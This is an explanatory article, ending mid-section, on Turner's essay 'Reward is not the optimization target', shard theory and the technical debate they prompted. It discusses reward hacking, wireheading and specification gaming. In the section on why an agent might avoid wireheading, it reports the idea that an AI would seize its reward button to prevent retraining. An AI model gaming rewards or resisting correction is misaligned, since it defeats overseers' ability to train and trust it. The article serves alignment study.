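# Shard theory and "Reward is not the optimization target": the arguments and their reception since 2022

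## What was in dispute, and what must a reader know to follow it?

"Reward is not the optimization target" is an essay that the AI researcher Alex Turner posted on the forum LessWrong on 25 July 2022. It concerns reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which an algorithm scores what the system does and adjusts the system accordingly. Turner argued that such training does not generally produce systems that pursue the score. Six weeks later, he and Quintin Pope published shard theory, an account of how values form in human brains and, they hoped, in trained neural networks. Both ideas grew out of the same collaboration. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, still quote the essay's title and argue over it in 2026, but work under the name of shard theory had largely slowed by 2024.

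The dispute starts from an ambiguity in the claim that reinforcement learning maximizes reward. The claim can mean that the training procedure searches for a system that scores well, or that the trained system is itself trying to score well. Hardly anyone disputes the first, but Turner denied that the second follows from it.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is easy to confuse with either claim. It holds that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximizing a running total of some number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a preference between possible histories can be expressed this way if and only if it obeys the four axioms of standard utility theory and a fifth, which governs how preferences change when an extra event comes first. This result is about which preferences a designer can write down as a reward,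 and it leaves open what a system trained on that reward will care about.

### Training by reward

Suppose an engineer wants a robot that clears litter from a room. A person presses a button each time a piece of litter lands in the bin. At every moment the robot's camera supplies a state, *s*, and the robot takes an action, *a*, such as turning left or closing its gripper. The policy, written π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*|*s*), is the rule that turns states into probabilities of actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters, the network's adjustable numbers. The reward is the number that the training algorithm receives after an action, which here is 1 if the person presses the button and 0 otherwise.

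The press comes at the end of a long string of movements, only some of which helped. Working out which ones did is the problem of credit assignment. A simple approach credits each action with its return, the sum of all the rewards that came after it, and shrinks later rewards by a discount factor. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with a factor of 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Useless movements also get credit when they happen to precede a press, but over many runs this credit tends to average out.

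REINFORCE is the simplest of the policy gradient methods, a family that also includes PPO, which AI companies have used to train language models. For a single step, and with discounting left aside, its update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\bigl(G - b(s)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In the formula, log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*|*s*) is the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> of this term gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that state. *G* is the return, and *b*(*s*) is the baseline, usually an estimate of the expected return from that state. Their difference sets the sign and size of the change, so an action becomes more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The learning rate η is a small constant that scales every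 step.

For example, suppose the robot faces a can on the floor, and its policy gives a probability of 0.2 to binning the can and 0.8 to driving past. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of binning, so the gradient of the log-probability is 0.8 for binning and −0.2 for driving past. The baseline is the expected reward, 0.2, and η is set to 1 to make the effect visible. If the robot bins the can, the parameter rises by (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability of binning rises from 0.20 to about 0.32. If it drives past, the parameter rises by (0 − 0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, and the probability rises to about 0.21.

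Without the baseline, the two changes would be 0.8 and 0. The average change, weighted by how often each action occurs, is 0.16 with or without the baseline, but the baseline reduces the variance from about 0.10 to 0.06. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged and affects only its variance, which can make learning faster and steadier.

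In this formula, reward multiplies a change to the parameters. The policy's input is the state, and the rule does not require the robot to receive the reward or know that it exists. The updates also, on average, move the parameters towards higher expected return. Both descriptions are correct, and people on different sides of the dispute tend to start from different ones.

REINFORCE is a model-free method, which means it adjusts the policy directly. A model-based method first learns to predict the consequences and reward of each action, then uses those predictions to plan. Turner's claim is harder to defend for model-based planners because they use expected reward to choose their actions. In September 2023 he added a note to the essay stating that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods. However, "model-free" describes the training algorithm, and a large network trained this way may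 still learn to predict consequences and plan.

### Terms for scoring well in the wrong way

Suppose the litter robot learns to tip out the bin and refill it, getting a button press for every item. This is specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and gives the everyday example of a student who copies another's homework to get a good mark. The robot's button still works as the engineer built it, but the engineer rewarded the wrong thing.

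If the robot rolls over to the button and presses it, it is reward tampering, which means interfering with the mechanism that produces the reward. The older word is wireheading, after the idea of a person who stimulates the pleasure centres of their own brain through a wire. The exact usage varies. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats wireheading as one kind of tampering with the reward function and "feedback tampering", where an agent influences the data from which the reward function is being learned, as another.

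Before 2022, some writers treated wireheading as close to inevitable in a capable enough learner. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealized learning agents, calls it "almost by definition" the most rational course for anyone who wishes to maximize rewards. That conclusion is hard to fault for an agent that wants to maximize rewards, but Turner asked whether training makes an agent want that.

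"Reward hacking" is the loosest term, since people use it for both specification gaming and reward tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which developers have to address by building the system so that the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, instead distinguishes training that reinforces unwanted behaviour because a faulty reward function scores it highly from a model's cheating on a task set in a prompt. The two often, but not always, occur together.

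Two other terms describe what motivates a system rather than what it does. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. The litter robot would meet the second condition if it reliably chose a filthy room with a button press over a clean room without one. Reward-seeking is a broader term. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking if it represents whatever is grading it and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The model may want the grader's approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model can therefore be reward-seeking without being a reward optimizer. It can also cheat without being either, as in the paper's example of a coding model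 that has picked up the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped and never reasons about reward.

Alignment researchers often sort such failures using a distinction from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the programmers want. The refilled bin is a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue that objective when the system has itself become an optimizer, meaning it searches for actions that serve some goal of its own. This is difficult because training compares policies by their outputs, so two policies that behave identically in training get identical scores even if their goals differ.

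A well-known game-playing agent, which Højmark and colleagues also mention, shows how this can go wrong even in a simple system. Its trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Turner remarks in passing that a pure reward optimizer would count as an inner success on this scheme, since it pursues exactly the signal it was trained on.

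### The forums and the authors

Both ideas first appeared as forum posts, and most of the argument over them has taken place in comments and further posts. LessWrong is a public discussion site on reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a sister site for alignment research with restricted membership, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Neither site uses journal-style peer review. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Users also accumulate karma, and votes from users with more karma carry more weight.

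A LessWrong post's karma mostly reflects first impressions, so the site holds a yearly review in which users reconsider posts about a year after the end of the year in which they were published. In *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, which announced the round that covered both ideas, the moderators asked reviewers whether a post's claims were accurate and whether anyone could test part of them. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that users published 5,330 posts in 2022 and nominated 579. Of these, 363 had the two votes needed to enter the review phase, and 168 received a written review and so went to the final ballot, where 333 people cast 5,007 votes. Voters could mark a post as good (1 point), important (4) or extremely important (9). Each had a budget of 500 points, and stronger votes used up disproportionately more of it. The voters were LessWrong users, so a high ranking shows that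 the community found a post valuable a year later, but it does not show that the post is right.

Turner had written his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, and he says in the essay that he too had held the view he criticizes there. In 2022 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. Turner credits the essay's main insight to conversations with Pope, who kept challenging his assumptions. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, CHAI's short notice of their joint work, states the theory's core claim that values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement.

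### Main events, 2022 to 2026

Most of the dates below come from the pingbacks under *Reward is not the optimization target*. A pingback is a link that LessWrong records automatically when a later post or comment cites an earlier one.

- **25 July 2022:** Turner posted the essay.
- **August 2022:** *Shard Theory*, an overview written in a training program for alignment researchers, presented the theory as a research program.
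- **4 September 2022:** Pope and Turner published *The shard theory of human values*.
- **6 October 2022:** Turner applied the theory in a plan for training an AI that values diamonds.
- **20 October 2022:** A critique of shard theory from behaviour genetics appeared.
- **15 November 2022:** Turner corrected the essay's account of what policy gradients reinforce.
- **1 March 2023:** A post invited predictions about shard-theory experiments on the inner workings of a network.
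- **15 June 2023:** Pope discussed shard theory at length on the alignment podcast AXRP (2023).
- **18 September 2023:** Turner added the note on the essay's scope.
- **2 February 2024:** LessWrong published the results of its 2022 review, with the essay fifth and the main shard theory post 49th.
- **15 October 2024:** A LessWrong user asked in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.
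- **4 December 2025:** *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* reopened the question of what training selects for.
- **19 December 2025:** Turner replied to readers who took reward hacking by language models as a refutation.
- **4 March 2026:** A post proposed toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward-seeking.
- **21 July 2026:** Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, reported a measure of reward-seeking that rose over the course of one model's reinforcement learning.

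## How does the argument that reward is not the optimization target run?

*Reward is not the optimization target* opens with a textbook's definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner thinks that many people, including the textbook's authors, take this to describe what a capable trained agent will try to do. He tries to replace that picture by following what a reward does to a network, one update at a time. The essay relies almost entirely on thought experiments and contains no equations or original experiments.

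### The definition and the claims

To illustrate the definition of a reward optimizer, Turner says that such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza without eating it than eat the pizza and receive no reward. The definition covers only what an agent chooses, and Turner adds that an agent can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to obtain it.

The essay's main claim is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not "intrinsically and primarily" value reward. This allows for agents that want reward only as a means, and for the weaker, secondary values around reward that Turner expects intelligent agents to have. The claim therefore doesn't quite match the definition of a reward optimizer. An agent that took reward over the task only to avoid being retrained would meet the definition, but it would not be a counterexample to the claim.

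Turner makes a separate claim about how to interpret reward functions. He writes that most practitioners think a reward function expresses how good each state or action is, so that rewarding a robot for binning litter means that binned litter is good. Turner prefers to call it a reinforcement schedule, a plan for when to strengthen which behaviour. Practitioners already treat it that way in reward shaping, where they add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. For example, an engineer might reward the litter robot for approaching a can, although approaching cans isn't the goal. Turner thinks this claim holds for any algorithm that computes local updates from reward, whereas the claim about what agents value may depend on the algorithm.

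In 2025 Turner said that the essay also makes a third claim, that reward is not by definition an agent's target. The essay's appendix quotes a survey of the field in which the agent's job is to find a policy that maximizes long-run reinforcement. That is true of the training procedure, but it is only a prediction about the trained policy and needs evidence. The third claim is the easiest to defend, and it would hold even if every agent trained from now on turned out to seek reward.

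### Pizza, litter and the button

The argument about values starts with someone going out for pizza with friends. The taste of the first bite releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment makes the thoughts and decisions that led up to it more likely in similar situations. These might include the thought that seeing friends will be fun, the knowledge that the shop is nearby, and the routine for lifting a slice to the mouth, none of which is about reward.

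Suppose instead that the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Credit assignment would strengthen that thought too, and over time the person would act more and more for the sake of reward. Turner accepts this as a path to wireheading, though credit assignment would also strengthen the ordinary thoughts about shops and slices. The effect of a reward depends on what the agent is already computing when it arrives, because Turner expects learning to build on existing concepts. For example, a person who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

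A policy gradient shifts each parameter according to how that parameter affects the probability of the action taken, without picking out the thoughts that led to the action. Turner knows that describing gradient updates in English may mislead. He writes, "I am not certain that my model is legit", but maintains that it is better than the usual talk of reward maximization.

Turner then describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The litter robot in the previous section is based on this example. To remove the suggestion of pleasure, Turner renames reward the "cognition-updater". After many presses, the network contains routines such as grabbing trash that appears near the centre of its view. If the robot then learns that the button triggers updates, it can predict that pressing the button itself would make it do so more often in future, but Turner sees no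 reason why it would want that. Considerations about trash drove the decisions that training strengthened, so they should drive the next decision too.

One objection is that a robot early in training might think "if I put this away, I will get reward" and have that thought strengthened. Turner responds by asking why, if the room is blue, the robot would not think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue" and come to care about blue walls. The comparison is imperfect because the robot's actions affect the reward but not the colour of the wall. Predicting reward is therefore more useful to a network than predicting wall colour.

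Turner also considers a robot that bumps the button by accident while exploring. Credit assignment would then make the robot more likely to press it again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model what pressing it does. A footnote compares this to keeping cocaine out of a child's crib. This concession makes the conclusion depend on what the robot happens to try during training.

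### Convergence theorems and exploration

Some theorems seem to remove that dependence. A convergence theorem gives conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to reach an optimal policy for its reward function. If those conditions held in practice, the robot would eventually learn the behaviour with the highest reward, even if that behaviour were pressing the button.

Turner illustrates this with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. When each action has one certain result, the update is

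$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\bigr]$$

where *s*′ is the state that the action leads to and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world gives a reward of 1,000, and a person stands 50 steps from the place where it can be taken. The first round of updates gives that place a value of 1,000, and each further round carries the value one step outwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's present position eventually gets a value of about 605. Unless something nearby is worth more, the resulting policy is to cross the world and take the drug.

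People do not generally live like this, and Turner argues that this is because the theorems' conditions fail outside small problems. Value iteration is given the reward of every state from the start, while a real learner has to find rewards by acting. An AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so real systems leave much unexplored, and Turner expects that to include wireheading. He concludes that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit". He agrees that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans for maximum reward, would wirehead, but he knows of no real training process that has AIXI as its limit.

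### A policy with three actions

A small calculation shows how much this argument from exploration can support. Suppose the litter robot faces a can and has three options: put the can in the bin, drive past it, or roll over to the button and hold it down. It has one adjustable number for each action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits θ into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total, so a higher logit means a more likely action. For a one-step choice like this, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected gradient on an action's logit as

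$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_a} = p_a\,(r_a - V)$$

where *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the action's probability, *r*<sub>*a*</sub> its reward and *V* the policy's average reward. With the numbers below, *V* is 0.5 × 1 + 0.499 × 0 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.6.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Expected gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the can | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 |
| Drive past | 0.499 | 0 | 0.499 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.2994 |
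| Hold the button | 0.001 | 100 | 0.001 × (100 − 0.6) = 0.0994 |

On average, training raises the logit for holding the button half as much as it raises the logit for binning, even though the robot bins cans 500 times as often. But 99.9% of that average increase comes from the one episode in a thousand in which the robot holds the button. If the policy stayed fixed, the chance that the robot would never hold the button in 1,000 episodes would be 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If the probability of holding the button were 0.000001, that chance would be 99.9%. In real training the policy would change, mostly in a way that makes the robot less likely to hold the button, because until the robot tries it, updates raise the logit for binning and leave the logit for the button almost unchanged.

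This supports Turner in one respect. If the robot never holds the button during a run, and the baseline comes from the rewards it has received, the engineer could change the button's reward from 100 to −100 without changing the policy the robot learns. The reward function ranks the button far above the bin, but that ranking doesn't affect what the robot learns until it holds the button. So a policy trained on a reward function need not maximize it, and the function works more like a schedule of reinforcement than a goal given to the robot.

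The calculation also partly supports Turner's critics. With the original numbers, there is a 63% chance that the robot holds the button at least once in 1,000 episodes. At a learning rate of 0.01, one such episode raises the probability of holding it again from 0.001 to about 0.0044, and further such episodes compound the effect. Lowering the initial probability to 0.000001 raises the average wait to a million episodes, but the robot could still discover the button. A capable system may not need to discover it by chance, since it could predict what the button does. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly objected that policies which choose actions for their expected reward will tend to outscore policies that just try to do the task.

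This robot is only three numbers and has no thoughts. But if its policy settled on the button, it would reliably choose reward over binning a can, and in this situation it would fit Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The argument from the pizza example is about which thoughts reward strengthens, so it doesn't apply to this policy, and only the difficulty of exploration keeps the policy from settling on the button.

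That protection has provable limits. Mei and colleagues prove that when the algorithm follows the exact expected gradient, a softmax policy converges to the optimal one, and the shortfall in reward after *t* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. But the starting point can greatly affect how long this takes. In one of their examples, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 is close to optimal after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy drifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to escape.

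For problems with many states, their proof also assumes that training starts in every state with positive probability. In their example, training never visits one state, so the gradient for behaviour there is zero and the policy can settle permanently on a wrong action. This is close to a formal version of Turner's point about wireheading, where the unvisited state is the one in which the robot controls the button.

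Real algorithms estimate gradients from sampled actions instead of computing them exactly. *Small steps no more* (2025), by several of the same researchers, shows that the sampled version also converges to the best action with probability 1 in one-step problems, at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. As an action's probability approaches 1, the updates in its favour shrink, so its probability never rises fast enough for the policy to stop trying all the others. The guarantee holds only in the limit. In simulations with four actions and ten runs at each learning rate, every run at rates of 1 and 10 converged quickly. After a million steps, one run at a rate of 100 and three at 1,000 were still far from the best action.

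Turner therefore goes too far with "even in spirit." In a one-step problem, a policy gradient eventually leads to the button, even without a plan to try everything. But this can take longer than any training run, and in larger problems the guarantee depends on visiting states that a sensible engineer would keep the robot away from.

### The argument from selection

Another argument for the opposing view, which does not rely on limits, is that training keeps whatever scores well, so it should produce agents that aim to score well. Turner accepts that training selects for reward but denies the conclusion. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves through itself and its relatives, yet the people it produced mostly want other things. This counterexample shows that selecting for something does not always produce an agent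 that pursues it, though it does not show how often selection fails to do so. Turner writes that even if reinforcement learning did turn out to produce reward optimizers, the selection argument alone would be too weak to establish it.

The essay also replies, more specifically, that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as for reward itself. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Training therefore gives an agent that wants reward no advantage over one that wants litter in the bin, if reward always accompanies that outcome.

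Equal selection need not produce an equal mixture, as Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* show. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published these simulations in July 2026, using softmax policies with three options like the robot above. If two options *i* and *j* earn the same reward, they have the same advantage *A* over the policy's average, and the gap between their logits changes at the rate

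$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_i - \theta_j) = A\,(p_i - p_j)$$

*A* is positive while worse options remain, so whichever of the two starts out more likely increases its lead. If both start out equally likely and the algorithm works from samples, the first few draws can decide which one ends up more likely.

Geodesic apply the same equations to motives. In their model, an aligned and a misaligned motive both lead to completing the task during training, but only the aligned one still does so in new situations. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two looked identical throughout training but behaved differently outside it. This simulation of a few equations is not direct evidence about language models, but it supports Turner's reply, because reward could not favor either motive. It also implies that the outcome depends heavily on what the network contains before reinforcement learning starts.

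The reply is weaker when reward and the intended goal diverge during training. Training favours a robot that tips out its bin and refills it over one that clears the room once, because refilling earns more reward. Geodesic model a similar case, in which honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a cheat always earns the reward. When the cheat started out rare, the policy learned honest work first, but with enough further training it learned to cheat. Such a policy may have acquired only a habit of cheating, without wanting reward. Still, training works against a goal each time it diverges from reward, and a desire for reward itself never diverges. Turner expects that many other things will also accompany reward perfectly, but this is less plausible for thousands of varied tasks with imperfect graders than for a maze with one red exit.

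*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, argues that three rival predictions about powerful AIs have the same justification. Some people expect these AIs to pursue reward, others expect the context-dependent patterns that Turner describes, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The shared justification is that an AI with the predicted motive would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. If so, selection for reward can rule out motives that score badly, but choosing among the rest requires other evidence.

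### Why an agent with other goals might avoid wireheading

Turner also argues that reward optimizers should be rare because an agent that already cares about something else has a reason not to become one. Suppose training has given the robot a goal of putting trash away, and the robot is intelligent enough to understand its own training. It can foresee that pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing until it no longer cared about trash. Less trash would then be put away, so the robot doesn't press the button. The same reasoning applies to most goals, so avoiding the button is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to favour the same intermediate steps.

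This argument works only if the goal forms first, and if the agent can both predict how training would change it and care about what happens after the change. An agent that cared only about the next few seconds would not have this reason to refuse. In the three-action example, refusing would mean giving a very low probability to holding the button. The agent would then be unlikely to hold it in a short run, but if it did, the update would still make that action more likely.

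Turner thinks this is also why people do not usually wirehead. They learn to care about things such as dogs, so they have reason not to become someone who cares only about stimulation. But in a footnote, Turner suggests that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. Pleasure may not be the same thing as the brain's reward signal, and Turner does not claim to know how the two are related. According to the essay, the best remaining evidence that trained agents might strongly value reward is that some people do.

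An agent that avoids wireheading can still be unsafe. Pope remarks in another footnote that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent updates to its values that it would not endorse. He classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but it could still leave engineers unable to retrain the robot.

Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe for an agent to maximize, because they are unlikely to get an agent that maximizes it. They should instead ask which rewards, given at which moments, will build good ways of thinking inside the network. He also argues that anyone who predicts wireheading should explain how thoughts about obtaining reward would come to dominate the agent's decisions. Turner still finds it useful to ask which policies would score highly, mainly to generate possible failures, which researchers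 can then check for plausibility.

### The correction of November 2022 and the gaps Turner acknowledged

The first version of *Reward is not the optimization target* made a stronger argument, which began with the claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. It held that agents which do not think about reward before getting it "will not become reward optimizers", because credit assignment would find no reward-oriented computations to reinforce. On 15 November 2022 Turner added a note saying that the claim about prior computations "is not true in general" for policy gradients. The revised text instead describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

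The earlier numbers for the litter robot show why the correction was needed. The robot had a 0.2 probability of binning the can, and doing so brought a reward 0.8 above the baseline. Suppose its log-odds of binning are a weighted sum of signals inside the network. One signal, which is on, represents "a button press is likely if I bin this", but its weight is zero, so it played no part in the decision. The gradient for that weight is still (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 1, the update multiplies this gradient by the 0.8 reward above baseline, raising the weight from 0 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. From then on, expecting a press makes the robot more likely to bin the can.

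Turner's replacement passage allows for this. He grants that credit assignment could connect a prediction that pizza will be rewarding to the routine for reaching for a wallet, and so create a new motive, but he calls this only one of the directions in which values could form. He also suggests that an agent probably moves towards reward optimization most directly when reward already motivates its decisions. The edit therefore replaced an argument that some agents could not become reward optimizers with a judgement about which outcomes are more likely. That judgement depends on what the network represents when training begins, and on whether those representations are active when rewards arrive.

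Turner had also named several things that might change the conclusion. The essay started from model-free methods that train a policy directly and covered only a few model-based setups. Turner thought the main lessons would carry over, but that the setup would strongly affect which values an agent develops. Turner also allowed that some reinforcement learning algorithm might reliably produce reward optimizers. A September 2023 note narrowed the essay's scope to model-free policy gradients.

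Another caveat is that broad training could favor thoughts about reward. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen those thoughts, while the skills specific to each task are strengthened by only one. Turner countered that training selects just as hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. In March 2026, *Physics of RL* presented a mathematical model of the caveat in which each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or skills local to that task. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice in one environment carries over partly to others. If reasoning about reward initially performs better than local skill and carries over at least as well, it eventually dominates as environments are added. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and the post proposes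 experiments on language models that could test them.

The essay's most consequential omission concerns pretrained language models, which it covers in one sentence. Turner wrote that putting one into a reinforcement learning setup changes the network's initial computations in a way he had "not yet tried to analyze". The question about blue walls assumes a learner with no more reason to think about reward than about paint. But before its first reinforcement learning update, a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about reward, graders and AI training, so its reasoning can already involve reward.

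## Which technical objections did the argument meet, and how far do they succeed?

Paul Christiano's objection concerns systems that already understand the world when reinforcement learning begins, which the essay barely discussed. In a comment under the essay, he argued that such a system will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so gradient descent should come to favour predicting the reward. He agreed that gradient descent does not find the best possible policy, and that trained policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything. But he saw no reason for training to fall short in the particular way Turner described.

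### Does training favour predicting the reward?

The objection depends on reward and task coming apart, which in practice they nearly always do. Suppose the litter robot's trainer sometimes presses the button for a can that has only rolled out of sight. A robot that predicts the trainer's presses can bin cans like any other robot and also collect these extra presses. Let Δ be the resulting gap in average reward between the two strategies, and *p* the probability that the policy uses the reward-predicting one. If each strategy has its own logit, the softmax gradient gives

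$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

So *p* rises whenever Δ is positive. How quickly it rises depends on the size of the gap and how common the strategy is at the start. The number of updates until *p* reaches one half, using the average gradient and a learning rate of 1, is as follows:

| Starting probability | Gap in reward | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | about 270 |
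| 1% | 0.02 | about 2,700 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | about 250,000 |

Even a small advantage is enough for a strategy to dominate eventually, but a rare strategy can take longer to do so than any training run lasts. In a real network the strategies would also share parameters, and simple habits might take less computation than predictions about the trainer. Christiano himself raised the possibility that a mix of heuristics could be faster or simpler than explicitly pursuing reward.

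Christiano also successfully challenged the essay's original claim that training cannot build reward-directed thinking where none exists. By that reasoning, he pointed out, GPT-3 should never have started to think about the meanings of words, since at first it had only statistical associations between them. Turner initially answered that GPT-3's training supplies exact gradients towards the desired output, which reinforcement learning does not. He later conceded that his emphasis on prior computations was imprecise or wrong "for reasons like this", and made the correction of November 2022.

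Turner kept a narrower version of the reply. He expects training to build the features that an agent needs to choose well. A network that learns to turn right when a maze's exit is on the right must distinguish exits from walls, but it does not need to represent the memory register that stores the reward. This is convincing for a maze, where knowing about the reward adds nothing to knowing where the exit is. But when the trainer is fallible, facts about the trainer help distinguish rewarded actions from unrewarded ones, so by Turner's own principle the network should learn them.

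The two also disagreed about what counts as an explanation. Christiano thought that if one model gets a lower loss than another, that is already a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn the first. Turner replied that this explains why an outcome should happen, but not the chain of causes that would bring it about. An appendix to an essay on AI takeover, on the blog Cold Takes, describes an experiment that could count in Turner's favour. Researchers would show that a pretrained model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will do something else, such as approach purple ones. Its author expected most people to think such results very hard to produce. The equivalent for reward would be a model that can predict its grader and would earn more reward by doing so, but does not.

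Even if Christiano is right about behaviour, the motive behind it is still an open question. *Fitness-Seekers*, a more recent statement of the selection argument from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, treats reward-seekers as one of several kinds of "fitness-seeker". One kind aims for high reward on the current training episode, while another aims for a high return on the individual action. The post doesn't give reward-seekers special status among these kinds.

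### Can an agent avoid the experiences that would change it?

Turner's main reply to Christiano extended the essay's argument about why an agent might leave the button alone. In his example, an agent has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries, and a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent stays out of the maze to protect its taste for raspberries, the expected update towards blueberries is zero. Turner accepted that an agent forced to wirehead would become a wireheader, and said his claim was therefore mostly about exploration and agents that influence their own training.

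Steven Byrnes, who thinks the human brain works roughly like a model-based reinforcement learner, defended the same idea with the example of drugs. An engineer would want a robot to have enough foresight not to drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happens. The same foresight would let it decline cocaine, if it predicted that addiction would replace its present aims. Byrnes suggested that early in training, while doing the task still earns reward, an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both. If it mostly wanted the task, it could later avoid situations where the two diverge. He also saw a risk that such an agent would lock in its values before the programmers had got them right. He took the essay to claim that an agent won't try to maximize reward, and would have written "won't necessarily" instead.

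Christiano answered that incomplete exploration can make an agent learn the task instead of the reward only if the two match perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another commenter said the condition might hold if reward and task differ only when the AI seizes control of the reward, because an agent can avoid that one case, as a person can avoid cocaine. But if people rate every answer an AI gives, it can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer they will rate highest. The agent then can't avoid the difference between reward and task, because it arises in ordinary episodes.

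Byrnes replied that other pressures could outweigh a slightly higher reward. Regularization, for example, penalizes some networks more than others regardless of their reward. In the two-strategy model, this is like subtracting a constant from Δ, so it protects the task-directed strategy only while Δ is small. Christiano's objection therefore succeeds for frequent grading errors that an agent can exploit during its normal work. The replies by Turner and Byrnes are strongest for rare and foreseeable opportunities, such as taking over the button.

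A commenter noted that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* seems to predict the opposite choice, with an agent that likes raspberries using foresight and taking the blueberry to protect that preference. Byrnes attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about how training works. If training resembles evolution and keeps or discards whole policies after each episode, a high score preserves the policy along with its goals. But if training adjusts parts of the agent as it goes along, as learning within a lifetime does, eating the blueberry strengthens the agent's desire for blueberries.

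Policy gradient methods can update at the end of an episode, but they adjust every parameter that affected the actions, so they don't exactly fit either picture. If the agent ate the blueberry because it reasoned that this would protect its interest in raspberries, the update could strengthen that reasoning too. The agent would then be seeking reward as a means to an end, which the essay's main claim allows.

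Christiano thought the evidence from people was weak. He said that human brains seem to do much more than search for a policy with high reward, and he doubted that reinforcement could explain details such as the fear of death or the desire for one's children to succeed. He agreed that people do not effectively maximize genetic fitness, but noted that they have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, which he expected further selection to strengthen. Turner replied that he had used the comparison with evolution only to show that the selection argument is not valid in general.

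### Rewards that training never finds

In December 2022 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC, developed the selection argument in a critique of shard theory. He argued that training on more kinds of task leaves fewer features that correlate perfectly with reward, so selection should increasingly favour strategies that directly optimize a representation of reward. In the coin-collecting game, for example, placing the coin at random would stop training from rewarding a policy that only runs to the right. Chan drew partly on work in which researchers rebalance a dataset's classes and retrain, which is generally enough to remove many misleading correlations.

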